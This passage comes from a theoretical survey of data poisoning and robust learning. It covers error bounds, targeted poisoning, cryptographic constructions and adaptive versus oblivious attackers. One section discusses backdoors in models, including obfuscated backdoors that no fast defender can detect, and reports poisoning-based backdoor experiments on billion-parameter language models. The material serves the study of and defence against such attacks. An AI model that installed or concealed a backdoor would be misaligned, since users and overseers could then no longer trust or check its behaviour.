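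Together, the two kinds of theorem show how rare a failure must be before a learner can prevent it. The derivation below uses the published theorems, but neither programme states its result.

Fix a failure, such as an error above 0.1, and suppose a learner withstands ηn replacements. By this we mean that for at least nine clean training sets in ten, no attacker with that budget can make the learner fail. The concentration argument that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for their attack shows that an attacker with unlimited computing power and a cap of √(n·ln(1/(pδ))) replacements succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. If ηn were as large as this cap for some δ below 0.9, the attacker would succeed more than one time in ten, which we have ruled out. Therefore

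ηn ≤ √(n·ln(1/(0.9p))), and hence p ≤ 1.1 · e^(−η²n).

A learner that withstands the replacement of 1 per cent of a million examples must therefore fail on clean data with a probability below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A learner that fails on one clean training set in a thousand cannot withstand 2,700 replacements in a million, whatever algorithm it uses. If the attacker must be fast, the same reasoning with the budget of Etesami and colleagues changes the exponent to −η²n/4, which raises the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

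We can check the derived bound against known results for the median. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the median's error is O(η) with probability 1 − τ if the sample has on the order of log(1/τ)/η² points. Solving for τ gives a failure probability of e^(−cη²n) for some constant c, which has the same form as the derived bound, where c is 1. A direct calculation gives c ≈ 2 if the threshold is just high enough for the median to withstand ηn replacements. The derived bound is therefore correct up to the constant in the exponent.

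The derivation also shows that some published guarantees are stronger than they look. The typical defence theorem guarantees a small error with probability 9/10 from about d/η² points. In 400 dimensions, η²n is then about 400, so without an attack the same error bound fails with probability at most about e^(−400). The learner is also almost certain to withstand an attack that uses half the budget. Suppose a training set is called vulnerable if ηn/2 replacements are enough to cause failure. Nine training sets in ten must be more than ηn/2 replacements away from every vulnerable set, because otherwise the full budget of ηn replacements would succeed too often. The same formula, with η/2 in place of η, then limits the probability of drawing a vulnerable set to about e^(−100).

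So a defence can protect against a failure only if clean data almost never produce it. Once the sample is big enough, clean data almost never produce a large error in the mean. They also rarely produce a classifier whose risk is well above its usual value, because risk, like the mean, averages over many examples. Clean data may produce a mistake on one particular input more often.

### Mistakes on one chosen input

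A loan applicant who wants a bank's model to approve one application cares only about that decision, whereas few attackers would care whether an estimate is off by 0.0067 or 0.03. In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the attacker knows the test input before altering the training data, and the learner does not. The natural measure of the attacker's success is the share of fresh inputs that such an attacker can get the classifier to mislabel. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) remarks that it is unclear how to define such an attack for parameter estimation, which has no test input.

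The attack theorem does not establish how many inputs are vulnerable in this way. Gao and colleagues proved that if the attacker's budget is a vanishing share of the data, as √n is, a learner can make the share of vulnerable inputs fall to zero as the training set grows. Their theorem applies to any class of rules that is learnable from clean data, provided some rule in the class labels every clean example correctly.

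The two learners are designed for attackers with different knowledge. If the attacker can replace b of n examples but cannot see the learner's random choices, the learner can train on a random subset of √(n/b) examples. With a million examples and 100 replacements, the subset has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any replaced example is at most 1 per cent. This method wastes nearly all the data, and it fails if the attacker knows which examples the learner will pick.

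Against a better-informed attacker, the learner splits the training set into blocks, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Gao and colleagues adapted this method from Levine and Feizi. Replacing one example can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 classifiers label a message genuine, an attacker has to change at least 20 votes to remove the majority, so 19 replacements cannot change the answer. The learner can report the number 19 with its answer as a certificate, though this does not guarantee that the label is correct.

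Gao and colleagues also attacked four standard kinds of model trained on real data, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional neural networks. The models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that a model that fits its training data closely is easier to mislead about one input. Two common techniques against overfitting, dropout and L2 regularisation, did not help against the attacks.

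### The cost of a rich class of rules

When the attacker controls a fixed share η of the data, some inputs always remain vulnerable. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke and colleagues show that the number depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. For linear filters, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. If some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error against a targeted attacker is η times the VC dimension, up to a constant factor.

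Suppose 20 newsletters each make up slightly less than 1 per cent of all mail, and the class contains a rule for every way of labelling them. An attacker with η at 1 per cent can replace every copy of one newsletter in the training set, so the learner has to guess its label. An attacker who has to act before knowing the test message can affect only one newsletter this way, which adds about half a percentage point to the risk. A targeted attacker removes whichever newsletter is about to be tested. All 20 newsletters, which make up nearly 20 per cent of all mail, are then vulnerable, and guessing their labels gives an error of about 10 per cent.

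The learner that achieves the optimal rate also takes a vote, among classifiers trained on about 7ηn blocks of examples. With a million examples and η at 0.01 per cent, the attacker can replace 100 examples, and there are 700 blocks of about 1,430 examples each. The attacker can spoil at most 100 votes, so a wrong majority requires at least 250 of the remaining classifiers to be wrong without interference. If the classifiers are wrong on 1 per cent of inputs on average, this can happen for at most 2.8 per cent of inputs.

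The method uses enough blocks to limit the share of votes the attacker can spoil, but few enough to give each classifier sufficient data. At this block size, a good learner's error within each block and the error of the vote are both of the order VC · η. The method uses no randomness, so the attacker gains nothing by knowing how it works.

The rate is discouraging for models with many features. The Enron spam data used to test Sever have 5,116 features per email, so VC · η is below 1 only if η is below about 0.02 per cent. But this rate is for the least favourable source of data. Gao and colleagues considered inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre. In that setting a learner can withstand any budget that grows more slowly than n/√d, whereas under the general rate the limit would be n/d. In 400 dimensions, n/√d is 5 per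 cent of the data and n/d is 0.25 per cent.

### When people disagree about the labels

People disagree about which messages are spam, so often no rule fits the data perfectly. Learners are then compared with OPT, the error of the best rule in the class. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a targeted attacker, even with a small budget, can force any deterministic learner to an error of about 2 · OPT. They also gave a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of (OPT + VC · η).

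The lower bound uses the same concentration of measure as the √n attack. Suppose the training set consists of 10,000 copies of one newsletter, each labelled by its recipient, and half of all recipients consider it spam. No learner can predict the next recipient's label with an error below 50 per cent. A learner that predicts the majority label achieves this error on clean data, but it is as fragile as the majority filter. An attacker who knows the next recipient's opinion can change 100 labels to give the opposite opinion a majority about 98 per cent of the time.

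A different deterministic rule would not help. As the share of recipients who say "spam" rises from 0 to 1, any sensible learner's chance of answering "spam" also rises from about 0 to about 1, so at some share it is one half. At that share, a few multiples of √n changes to almost any training set are enough to produce the wrong answer, so the error is close to 1, although OPT is at most one half.

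*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomised learners can avoid this. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable error is OPT plus a constant multiple of √(VC · η). The paper's learner picks a rule at random, and a rule's probability of being picked falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes on the training set, so altering a few examples changes the probabilities only slightly. The method comes from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one person's data.

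A simpler learner shows why this works for the newsletter. It picks a random threshold between 40 and 60 per cent and outputs "spam" if the share of spam labels exceeds it. An attacker who alters 1 per cent of the labels moves the share by one percentage point, which changes the output only if the threshold lies between the old and new shares. The chance of that is one in 20, so the error rises from 50 to 55 per cent, rather than to 98 per cent.

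The learner loses some accuracy on clean data as a result. If 55 per cent of recipients say "spam", it predicts "not spam" a quarter of the time, which adds 2.5 percentage points to its error. A narrower range of thresholds would reduce this loss but make the attack more effective. The best compromise is a range whose width is proportional to √η, which is why the optimal rate contains a square root.

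An attacker gains nothing here from seeing the learner's threshold, because the recipients' opinions do not depend on it and the share of spam labels is rarely close enough to it to exploit. Chornomaz and colleagues proved more generally that any learner that relies on secret random choices can be converted into one that does equally well when the attacker sees them. So when no rule fits the data perfectly, a learner needs random choices to get close to OPT, but it does not need to hide them from the attacker.

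### How far an attacker can move an estimate

A classifier's error against a targeted attacker comes from inputs it gets wrong anyway and inputs whose predicted label the attacker can change. To measure the second kind, one compares the attacked classifier with the one that clean data would have produced, which does not depend on the true labels. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a similar comparison for estimates. An estimator's *empirical sensitivity* is the furthest an attacker can move it from its value on the clean sample by replacing ηn points.

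The usual robustness guarantees only loosely limit how far an attacker can move an estimate. If an attacker replaces one of 10,000 standard normal draws, the guarantee for the median places both the clean and the corrupted median within about 0.01 of the true mean, so the guarantee allows them to be roughly that far apart. But one replacement moves the median at most to a neighbouring data point, typically about 0.00025 away.

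Conversely, an estimator that is accurate on clean data and has low sensitivity is robust in the usual sense, because its estimate from corrupted data is close to its estimate from clean data, which is close to the truth.

Iverson and colleagues proved a lower limit on sensitivity for the mean of a Gaussian in d dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. If an estimator's error on clean data is of the best possible order, √(d/n), its sensitivity is at least of the order

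η + √(ηd/n).

The first term arises because an accurate estimator has to follow real changes in the mean. An attacker who replaces ηn points can imitate a change of size η, so the estimator has to move by about that much. For the same reason, no estimator can avoid an error of order η. The argument for the first term fails for very small budgets, where a different argument gives the same result.

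The second term arises even when the replacement points are not malicious. Suppose someone replaces 100 of 10,000 points in 400 dimensions with fresh draws from the same source. The sample average moves by about 0.028. Any accurate estimator must move by a similar amount, because its value must vary from one clean sample to the next by about √(d/n), which is 0.2 here. If the sample is split into 100 blocks of 100 points, the squared effects of redrawing each block must add up to at least the squared variation, so redrawing a typical block moves the estimate by at least about 0.2/√100 = 0.02.

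In one dimension, with 100 replacements among 10,000 points, the limit is on the order of 0.01, about the size of the sampling error. Switching from the average to the median therefore did not stop the attack on the 10,000 measurements. Every accurate estimator moves by roughly its own sampling error when an attacker replaces √n points, which is enough for the attacker to determine the answer to any yes-or-no question if either answer would be equally likely on clean data.

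An estimator based on work by Chen, Ding and others matches the lower limit up to logarithmic factors, but it is too slow to run. A fast version has a sensitivity of the order η + √(η√(d/n)). With 10,000 points in 400 dimensions and η at 1 per cent, this is about 0.055, compared with 0.03 for the slow version, ignoring constants and logarithms. Iverson and colleagues leave open whether a fast and accurate estimator can close this gap.

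## Whether it helps that the attacker has limited computing power

Cryptography is possible only because attackers have limited computing power. Anyone who intercepts a long message encrypted with a 128-bit key could in principle try all 2¹²⁸ keys until readable text appeared, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about 10¹⁹ years. The defence theorems, however, cover attackers with unlimited computing power, even those whose attacks would take that long to prepare. A learner that had to withstand only fast attackers might be able to guarantee a smaller error.

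### Poisoning takes little computation

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody asked in 2018 whether limits on the attacker's computing power could help the learner. Their √n attack was discouraging because it runs in polynomial time. Etesami and colleagues then reduced the attack's budget to within a constant factor of what an attacker with unlimited computing power needs.

Restricting the attacker to fast programs does not lower the Ω(η) limit on the error in estimating a Gaussian mean either. This is an inference from the two-Gaussian argument, not a published theorem. When the true source is the first Gaussian, the attacker draws its outliers from the region where the second Gaussian has the higher density. A short program can do this by drawing a number from the second Gaussian and comparing the two densities there, p for the first and q for the second. If p is at least q, it discards the number.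 Otherwise it keeps the number with probability 1 − p/q. With η at 1 per cent, it keeps about one number in a hundred, so producing 10,000 outliers for a training set of a million takes about a million draws, or less than a second on a laptop. In higher dimensions, the program fills in the other coordinates with ordinary Gaussian noise.

Some of the other limits come from even simpler attacks, such as putting every outlier at one point or relabelling half the copies of a newsletter. For data with bounded variance, the filter's guarantee is already within a constant factor of the limit, so assuming that the attacker has limited computing power could improve it by at most a constant factor.

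Limited computing power can therefore protect a learner only when harmful changes are hard to find, and these are easy.

### Harmful changes that nobody can find

A year later, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody co-wrote a paper with a more hopeful result, this one about evasion. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task in which small harmful changes to test inputs exist, but no fast attacker can find them without breaking a standard kind of cryptography.

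The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone with only the public key cannot feasibly sign a different message, even after seeing a signed one. Such schemes exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, though nobody has proved it.

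Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 1 per cent of ordinary mail, but an attacker can fool it on most messages by changing 50 bits. Garg and colleagues create a new task from this one by changing how the source produces the filter's inputs.

1. Draw a message and its label from the original source.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign the message with the private key.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key after many of the bits have changed.
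4. Output the message, the signature and the encoded public key as one input, with the original label.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. If the check fails, it reports tampering. Otherwise it gives the old filter's answer.

An attacker who changes the message now needs a valid signature for the changed version. Forging one under the existing key is infeasible for a fast attacker. The attacker could instead substitute their own public key, but this means changing a large part of the encoded key. If the encoded key has 10,000 bits and the code can correct 1,000 errors, an attacker limited to 1,000 changes cannot do it. Against fast attackers with that limit, the classifier's risk stays at 1 per cent, apart from a negligible chance of forgery.

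An attacker with unlimited computing power changes the same 50 bits of the message and then tries every possible signature until one passes the check. With 256-bit signatures, there are about 10⁷⁷ to try, but the attack changes at most 306 bits in total. This gap appears only if the signatures are short, which requires one-way functions that are especially hard to invert.

Each input gets a new key pair for two reasons. With one permanent pair, the learner would need the public key as extra information, whereas learning theory normally gives it only examples. Also, nobody without the private key could draw new examples from the source.

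The guarantee has two weaknesses. An attacker can change a single bit of any message to get it rejected as tampered with, and the definition does not count this as a successful attack. Also, anyone can generate a key pair, so a signature shows only that nobody has changed the message since it was signed. A spammer can sign a misspelled advertisement like any other sender. The construction protects against someone who intercepts a message, which is not how spammers usually work.

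Garg and colleagues removed the first weakness with a second task, in which the classifier must always choose one of two labels. Each input contains many copies of a signature, and the label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes more changes than it is allowed, and would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. Fast attackers therefore almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool the classifier on half of all inputs. But this task involves learning only whether a signature is valid, whereas the first construction works with any existing classifier. It is an open question whether natural tasks such as image classification can have a similar gap.

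### Why signatures do not stop poisoning

Garg and colleagues assume that the training data are clean. Their construction would not stop the √n poisoning attack, because the attacker can draw a new message, generate a key pair and sign the message, as the source does. The attacker's examples all have valid signatures and correct labels.

Signatures help against evasion because a valid signature depends on every bit of the message, which breaks the fast attack's assumption that the features of an input are independent. The poisoning attack requires only that the training examples be independent of one another, and they remain independent when each is signed separately.

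An email provider could instead have a trusted employee sign each training example with a secret key. A fast attacker could not then insert its own examples after the signing. This precaution is useful because it lowers η, but it does not reduce the harm from examples that someone altered before the employee signed them.

### A gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a learner's classifiers have a risk of at most 1 per cent against fast attackers, but at least 50 per cent against attackers with unlimited computing power. Then a fast algorithm can generate puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that no fast algorithm can solve except with negligible probability. The theorem assumes that a fast algorithm can draw examples from the source and check whether two inputs are close enough.

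Each puzzle comes from training the learner on fresh data and drawing a test input. The solver must find a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. At least half of these puzzles have a solution, because an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds that often. A fast algorithm can solve at most one in a hundred, because fast attacks succeed no more often than that. Each puzzle can be written as a logical formula, and solving it means finding values for the variables that make the formula true. Combining many formulas into one that requires solving, say, a quarter of them gives a puzzle that almost always has a solution. Combining the puzzles further makes them almost impossible to solve quickly.

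A proof of such a gap without unproven assumptions would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. The construction needs one-way functions, which make it possible to generate a hard puzzle together with its solution, but the converse gives only hard puzzles whose solutions may be unknown to everyone. Whether a gap also implies one-way functions is an open question.

### Codes and data streams

Researchers in coding theory have studied attackers with limited computing power for longer. A sender encodes a message as a longer string of bits, called a codeword, and an adversary changes some of the bits in transit. If the adversary has unlimited computing power, the receiver can be sure of recovering the message only when fewer than a quarter of the bits are wrong. This is because any binary code that is not extremely wasteful has two codewords that differ in at most about half their bits. The adversary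 can change half of those differing bits to produce a string equally far from both codewords. The receiver then cannot tell which one the sender chose, just as a learner cannot tell which of two Gaussians produced the data before it was corrupted.

Lipton (1994) proposed limiting the adversary to polynomial time in *A new approach to information theory*. In 2005 Micali, Peikert and colleagues showed in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that the receiver can then recover the message when almost half the bits are wrong. The sender signs each message, together with a counter, before encoding it. The receiver computes a short list of the messages that could have led to the received string and discards those without a valid signature. The adversary cannot forge a signature, but it may be able to make an old signed message appear on the list, so the receiver picks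 the valid message with the highest counter.

This method defeats the midpoint attack because the adversary would need a second validly signed codeword with a higher counter, which only the sender can produce. Micali and colleagues show that recovery at such high error rates becomes impossible if the sender's secret key, the counter or the limit on the adversary's computing power is dropped. In more recent codes, the sender and receiver share a random seed that may be public. Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2026) report in *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors* that these codes also achieve much better combinations of message length and error tolerance than is possible against unlimited adversaries. Silbak and Wichs show in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors* that randomised codes imply one-way functions, so cryptographic assumptions are again unavoidable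 for some of these codes.

A learner estimating a mean has no equivalent of the sender's signature. Both Gaussians in the lower bound are public, so the attacker can easily compute the distribution halfway between them. When most of the data are outliers, the learner can produce a short list of candidate means, much like the receiver's list of messages, but no candidate comes with proof that it is genuine.

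Algorithms for data streams are closer to the signature construction. Suppose a bank wants to track roughly how many of its million accounts have a non-zero balance as transactions arrive. This is a version of counting distinct items in which items can also be removed. The bank's program has only 10,000 bits of memory, all visible to an attacker. There are 2^1,000,000 possible sets of accounts that each contain one pound, but only 2^10,000 possible memory states, so two different sets must lead to the same state. An attacker who finds such a pair can deposit a pound in each account of the second set, then withdraw a pound from each account of the first. Some balances are now non-zero, but the memory is in the same state as if the deposits had also gone to the first set, which would have left every balance at zero. The program therefore cannot give a reliable answer.

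An attacker with unlimited computing power can always find such a pair by searching. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys methods for this setting, including some for counting distinct items, that are secure against an attacker with limited computing power. These methods use cryptography to compress data so that dangerous pairs exist but nobody can feasibly find one.

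### When the learner lacks computing power

Limits on computing power can also hurt the defender. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe two tasks in which the training data contain enough information to find a classifier that withstands small changes to its inputs, but no fast learner can find one. For one task, they proved this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. For the other, they proved it for all fast algorithms under a cryptographic assumption.

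The cryptographic task uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Each input in the first class is a 0 followed by the generator's output, and each input in the second is a 1 followed by truly random bits. Without an attacker, a learner only has to read the first bit. But an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every input, so that the learner must distinguish pseudorandom from random strings. This generator has a secret number, called a trapdoor, that makes the distinction easy. A classifier with the trapdoor built in is therefore robust, but a fast learner cannot discover the trapdoor from examples.

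In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) point out that this classifier is fast only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it has to try every combination of bits that might have changed. They solve this problem by using an error-correcting code to encode each input, which consists of a random string x and one further bit. That bit is the value of a secret function at x in the first class and the opposite value in the second. As before, an unprotected bit at the front gives the label away. A classifier that knows the secret function can correct the attacker's changes, compute the function at x and compare the result with the encoded bit. It works even if the attacker changes an eighth of the bits. The secret function is pseudorandom, so no fast learner can predict its values from examples.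 If the task instead uses a function that no fast algorithm can compute, a robust classifier still exists, but no fast one does.

These tasks use much the same cryptography as the signature construction, but the attacker only has to overwrite one bit, and the learner faces the infeasible problem. Garg and colleagues combined both ideas in a single task. Every fast learner for it produces classifiers that an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool on almost every input, but the task has a classifier that withstands all fast attackers.

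Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse here. Any task that has a fast robust classifier which is infeasible to learn can be used to build one-way functions. They would be very surprised if cryptography arose from natural tasks such as recognising images, so they suggest, as an optimistic reading, that where a robust classifier for a natural task exists, a fast way of finding it may exist as well. But their definition of "infeasible to learn" requires a single fast attack that defeats every classifier a fast learner could produce, so a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

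### Detecting a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers, and work normally on almost all others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines backdoor defence as a game in which the attacker can rewrite the model in any way and doesn't have to act through the training data.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original classifier f from some class.
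2. Chance picks a trigger from the source.
3. The attacker chooses a second classifier from the same class, which must disagree with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the second classifier with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could pick the trigger before choosing f, it could choose an f that already behaved oddly there, then remove the oddity to produce the altered classifier. The defender could not tell the original classifier from the altered one.

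With unlimited time, the defender can use the voting method that Hanneke and colleagues designed against targeted poisoning. Suppose the class has VC dimension 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender labels about 20,000 random inputs with the suspect classifier and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. There is at most a one-in-five chance that the two classifiers disagree on at least one of these random inputs. The defender repeats this many times with new inputs, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer. With this method, the defender loses the game only about 0.15 per cent of the time. In general, the best possible defence loses with a probability proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of one half.

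The method is too slow in general, because its prediction step takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can win with high probability whenever ε is small enough. They compare this with *efficient learnability*, which means that a polynomial-time learner can find an accurate classifier from clean examples, whatever distribution the inputs come from.

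| Class of classifiers | Efficiently learnable | Efficiently defendable |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Yes |
| A large collection of random functions | No | Yes |
| Small decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Unknown | Yes |
| All polynomial-size circuits | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

A learnable class is defendable because a fast learner can replace the slow prediction step. The random functions are trivially defendable because any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid second classifier.

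Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the leaf the input reaches. The defender only has to count the tests, and does not have to learn anything. Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and ε is about one in a trillion, or 2⁻⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches its leaf after a tests in the original tree and b tests in the altered tree, the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. In the original tree, each leaf 20 or more tests deep receives at most one random input in a million. Since there are only 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of going that deep. The trigger must therefore almost always go through more than 20 tests in the altered tree, and a defender who raises the alarm at 20 tests is rarely wrong.

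For general circuits, the attacker can use *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly work out how it was made. The original classifier is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The altered one gives the opposite answer at the trigger, and its obfuscated code contains too little information to work out the original answer there. No fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, although detection would be easy with the function's secret key.

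The definition limits only the defender's computing power. The positive results hold against every attacker, including fast ones. The obfuscation attack runs in polynomial time, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time would not make general circuits defendable. Limiting the attacker might still help for some classes between those covered by the positive results and general circuits.

### Backdoors installed by poisoning

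An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. The trigger could be a particular word, which defenders can block once they know it. A secret rule that many different inputs satisfy is more dangerous, because the attacker can always produce new inputs that satisfy it. If the rule were as hard to discover as a cryptographic key, no defender using a fast algorithm could work it out from examples.

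*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that no fast algorithm can learn, if information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. A model with a working backdoor responds differently to new inputs that satisfy the rule, so whoever trained it has learned the rule from labelled examples. If fast training can do this, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Limited computing power therefore restricts the attacker in this setting, because it rules out the triggers that would be hardest to discover.

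Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the secret meant solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender can inspect the whole model and has representative examples of triggers, which may be difficult to get before an attack. It also does not cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly or designs the poisoned inputs around the secret.

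Kaneko's result is about finding triggers, not about estimation error or classifier risk. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that limiting a poisoning attacker to polynomial time reduces either. *Training Witnesses* (2026) relies on a polynomial-time adversary, but it deals with a dishonest trainer who might misreport how a model was trained, not with corrupted data.

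## Whether it matters that the attacker sees the data first

Most defence theorems hold even when the attacker reads the whole sample before changing it, and in the √n attacks the attacker must see each example before deciding whether to replace it. If the training set is kept secret, the attacker may still know the true source and the learner's algorithm, but must choose its changes before the data is drawn.

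For some algorithms, it makes a large difference whether the attacker sees the data first. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that reads fair coin tosses and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, it accepts about 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who sees the tosses can always make the program accept by changing at most 50 of them. An oblivious attacker, who must act before the tosses, can only bias the coin. The number of heads still has a standard deviation of about 50, so the program still accepts about 1 per cent of the time.

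Against the majority filter, by contrast, an oblivious attacker does as well as one who sees the data. An attacker who sees the million training messages needs to replace at most about 1,200 of them to make the filter fail 99 per cent of the time. An oblivious attacker can achieve the same failure rate by turning genuine mail that makes up 0.12 per cent of the total into spam. This raises the expected number of spam messages by 1,200, or 2.4 standard deviations, so spam has the majority about 99 per cent of the time.

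Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked whether every algorithm that withstands oblivious attackers can be converted into one that withstands adaptive attackers. They proved that statistical query algorithms, which use only averages, need no conversion, because an attacker who can corrupt a given share of the data can shift an average by about the same amount with or without seeing the sample. For other algorithms, they proposed random subsampling as a simple conversion and proved that it works when the attacker can only add examples. Blanc and Valiant later proved that it works for every kind of corruption.

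### A price for every change

To cover every kind of corruption at once, Blanc and Valiant use a *cost function* ρ, where ρ(x, y) is the price of changing an example x into y. Leaving an example alone costs nothing, and an infinite price forbids a change. The adaptive attacker sees the sample x₁, …, xₙ and may turn it into any y₁, …, yₙ whose average price is at most 1:

(1/n) · Σ ρ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ 1.

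The oblivious attacker replaces the source distribution with another, and the learner receives independent draws from the replacement. The attacker must choose a replacement whose draws can be produced by changing draws from the source at an average penalty of at most 1.

Under strong contamination, the attacker can make any change it likes to at most a fraction η of the examples. At a corruption rate of 1 per cent, that is one example in a hundred. Other kinds of corruption allow different changes.

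| Corruption | Changes allowed | Price | Degree D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong contamination | Any example into any other | 1/η | Number of possible examples |
| Changed labels, two classes | One label into the other | 1/η | 2 |
| Deletion | Any example into a blank | 1/η | 2 |
| Addition | A blank into any example; a share η of the data starts out blank | 0 | About the number of possible examples |

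The degree D is the largest number of values that a single example can end up with, including its original value.

### Running the old algorithm on a random subsample

Suppose an algorithm succeeds against oblivious attackers with n examples. To withstand adaptive attackers, the learner collects a larger sample of m examples, which the attacker may corrupt, and then runs the old algorithm on n of them, picked at random. Blanc and Valiant proved that this is enough for any cost function if

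m = O(n⁴(ln D)²/γ⁴).

For any yes-or-no property of the output, such as having an error above 0.1, the adaptive and oblivious attackers' best chances of causing it differ by at most the tolerance γ.

In the coin example, the learner might pick 10,000 tosses at random from a million. The number of heads among them again has a standard deviation of about 50. The attacker does not know which tosses the learner will pick, so it cannot make the number of heads a multiple of 100.

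Subsampling also weakens the √n attack. If m is n⁴, the attack replaces on the order of √m = n² examples. A random subsample of n examples then contains, on average, about n × n²/n⁴ = 1/n altered ones, so the learner usually sees none. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data still controls about the same share of the subsample, but could have done so without seeing the data first.

The guarantee requires a great deal of data. For n = 100, γ = 0.1 and an attacker who changes labels, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹¹ examples, ignoring the constant. If the attacker can replace whole messages of 1,000 bits, ln D is about 693 and the figure rises to about 5 × 10¹⁷. Someone with a million examples could run the old algorithm on only about 30 of them, even if the factors for D and γ were left out of the formula. The formula covers the worst case over all algorithms, so a particular task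 may need far fewer examples. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners try subsampling if they cannot tell which model of corruption fits their data.

They also conclude that hiding a data set adds little robustness. An owner with plenty of data can publish it, as long as nobody learns which examples the algorithm will use until the attacker has finished. The theorem does not measure the value of hiding the source, because even the oblivious attacker knows it.

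### Why the subsample removes the advantage

The theorem cannot be proved by showing that a single oblivious attacker can imitate any adaptive one, because this is false even for coin tosses. Suppose an adaptive attacker may change up to half of the tosses. It counts heads and tails and flips whichever is rarer, so the data end up all heads or all tails, with equal chances. Any two tosses then agree. No oblivious attacker can produce this pattern, because its tosses would be independent, and independent tosses that are heads half the time disagree half the time.

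But a random choice between two oblivious attackers, one that makes every toss heads and one that makes every toss tails, does produce it. A random choice between two attackers cannot cause a failure more often than the better of the two does. So for any given failure, one of them causes it at least as often as the adaptive attacker. Blanc and Valiant prove that there is always some random choice of oblivious attackers that imitates the subsampled data to within γ.

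To find it, they sort the possible corrupted data sets into cases and match each case with one oblivious attacker. Within a case, the n subsampled examples must be nearly independent, and their distribution must be one that an oblivious attacker can produce without exceeding its limit on corruption.

If every data set is its own case, independence is easy to achieve, because n random picks from a much larger data set rarely include the same example twice. But the data set may hold a few thousand values from a source with billions of equally likely ones, and no oblivious attacker is allowed to change the source enough to shrink it to those few thousand. If all data sets form a single case, the change to the source is within the attacker's limit, but the examples may depend on one another, as the coin tosses do.

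The proof finds a compromise by revealing k of the corrupted examples, picked at random, and treating each possible result as a case. In the coin example, one revealed toss determines all the others. In general, the examples can share only a limited amount of information, and revealing enough of them uses it up, which leaves the rest nearly independent. But k must be small compared with m. Otherwise the revealed examples could carry so much information about the remaining clean data that the distribution in that case would no longer be affordable. Up to constants, the errors from dependence and from price are

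n√(ln D/k) and n√(k · ln D/m).

Setting the error from dependence equal to γ gives k = n² ln D/γ². Setting the error from price equal to γ then gives the theorem's sample size, m = n⁴(ln D)²/γ⁴.

### Tasks for which secrecy saves data

The larger sample is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a provider wants to know whether its mail comes from 10,000 senders or from a million, all equally active. It can check whether any sender appears twice. Among 300 messages, the chance of a repeat is 99 per cent with 10,000 senders but only about 4 per cent with a million.

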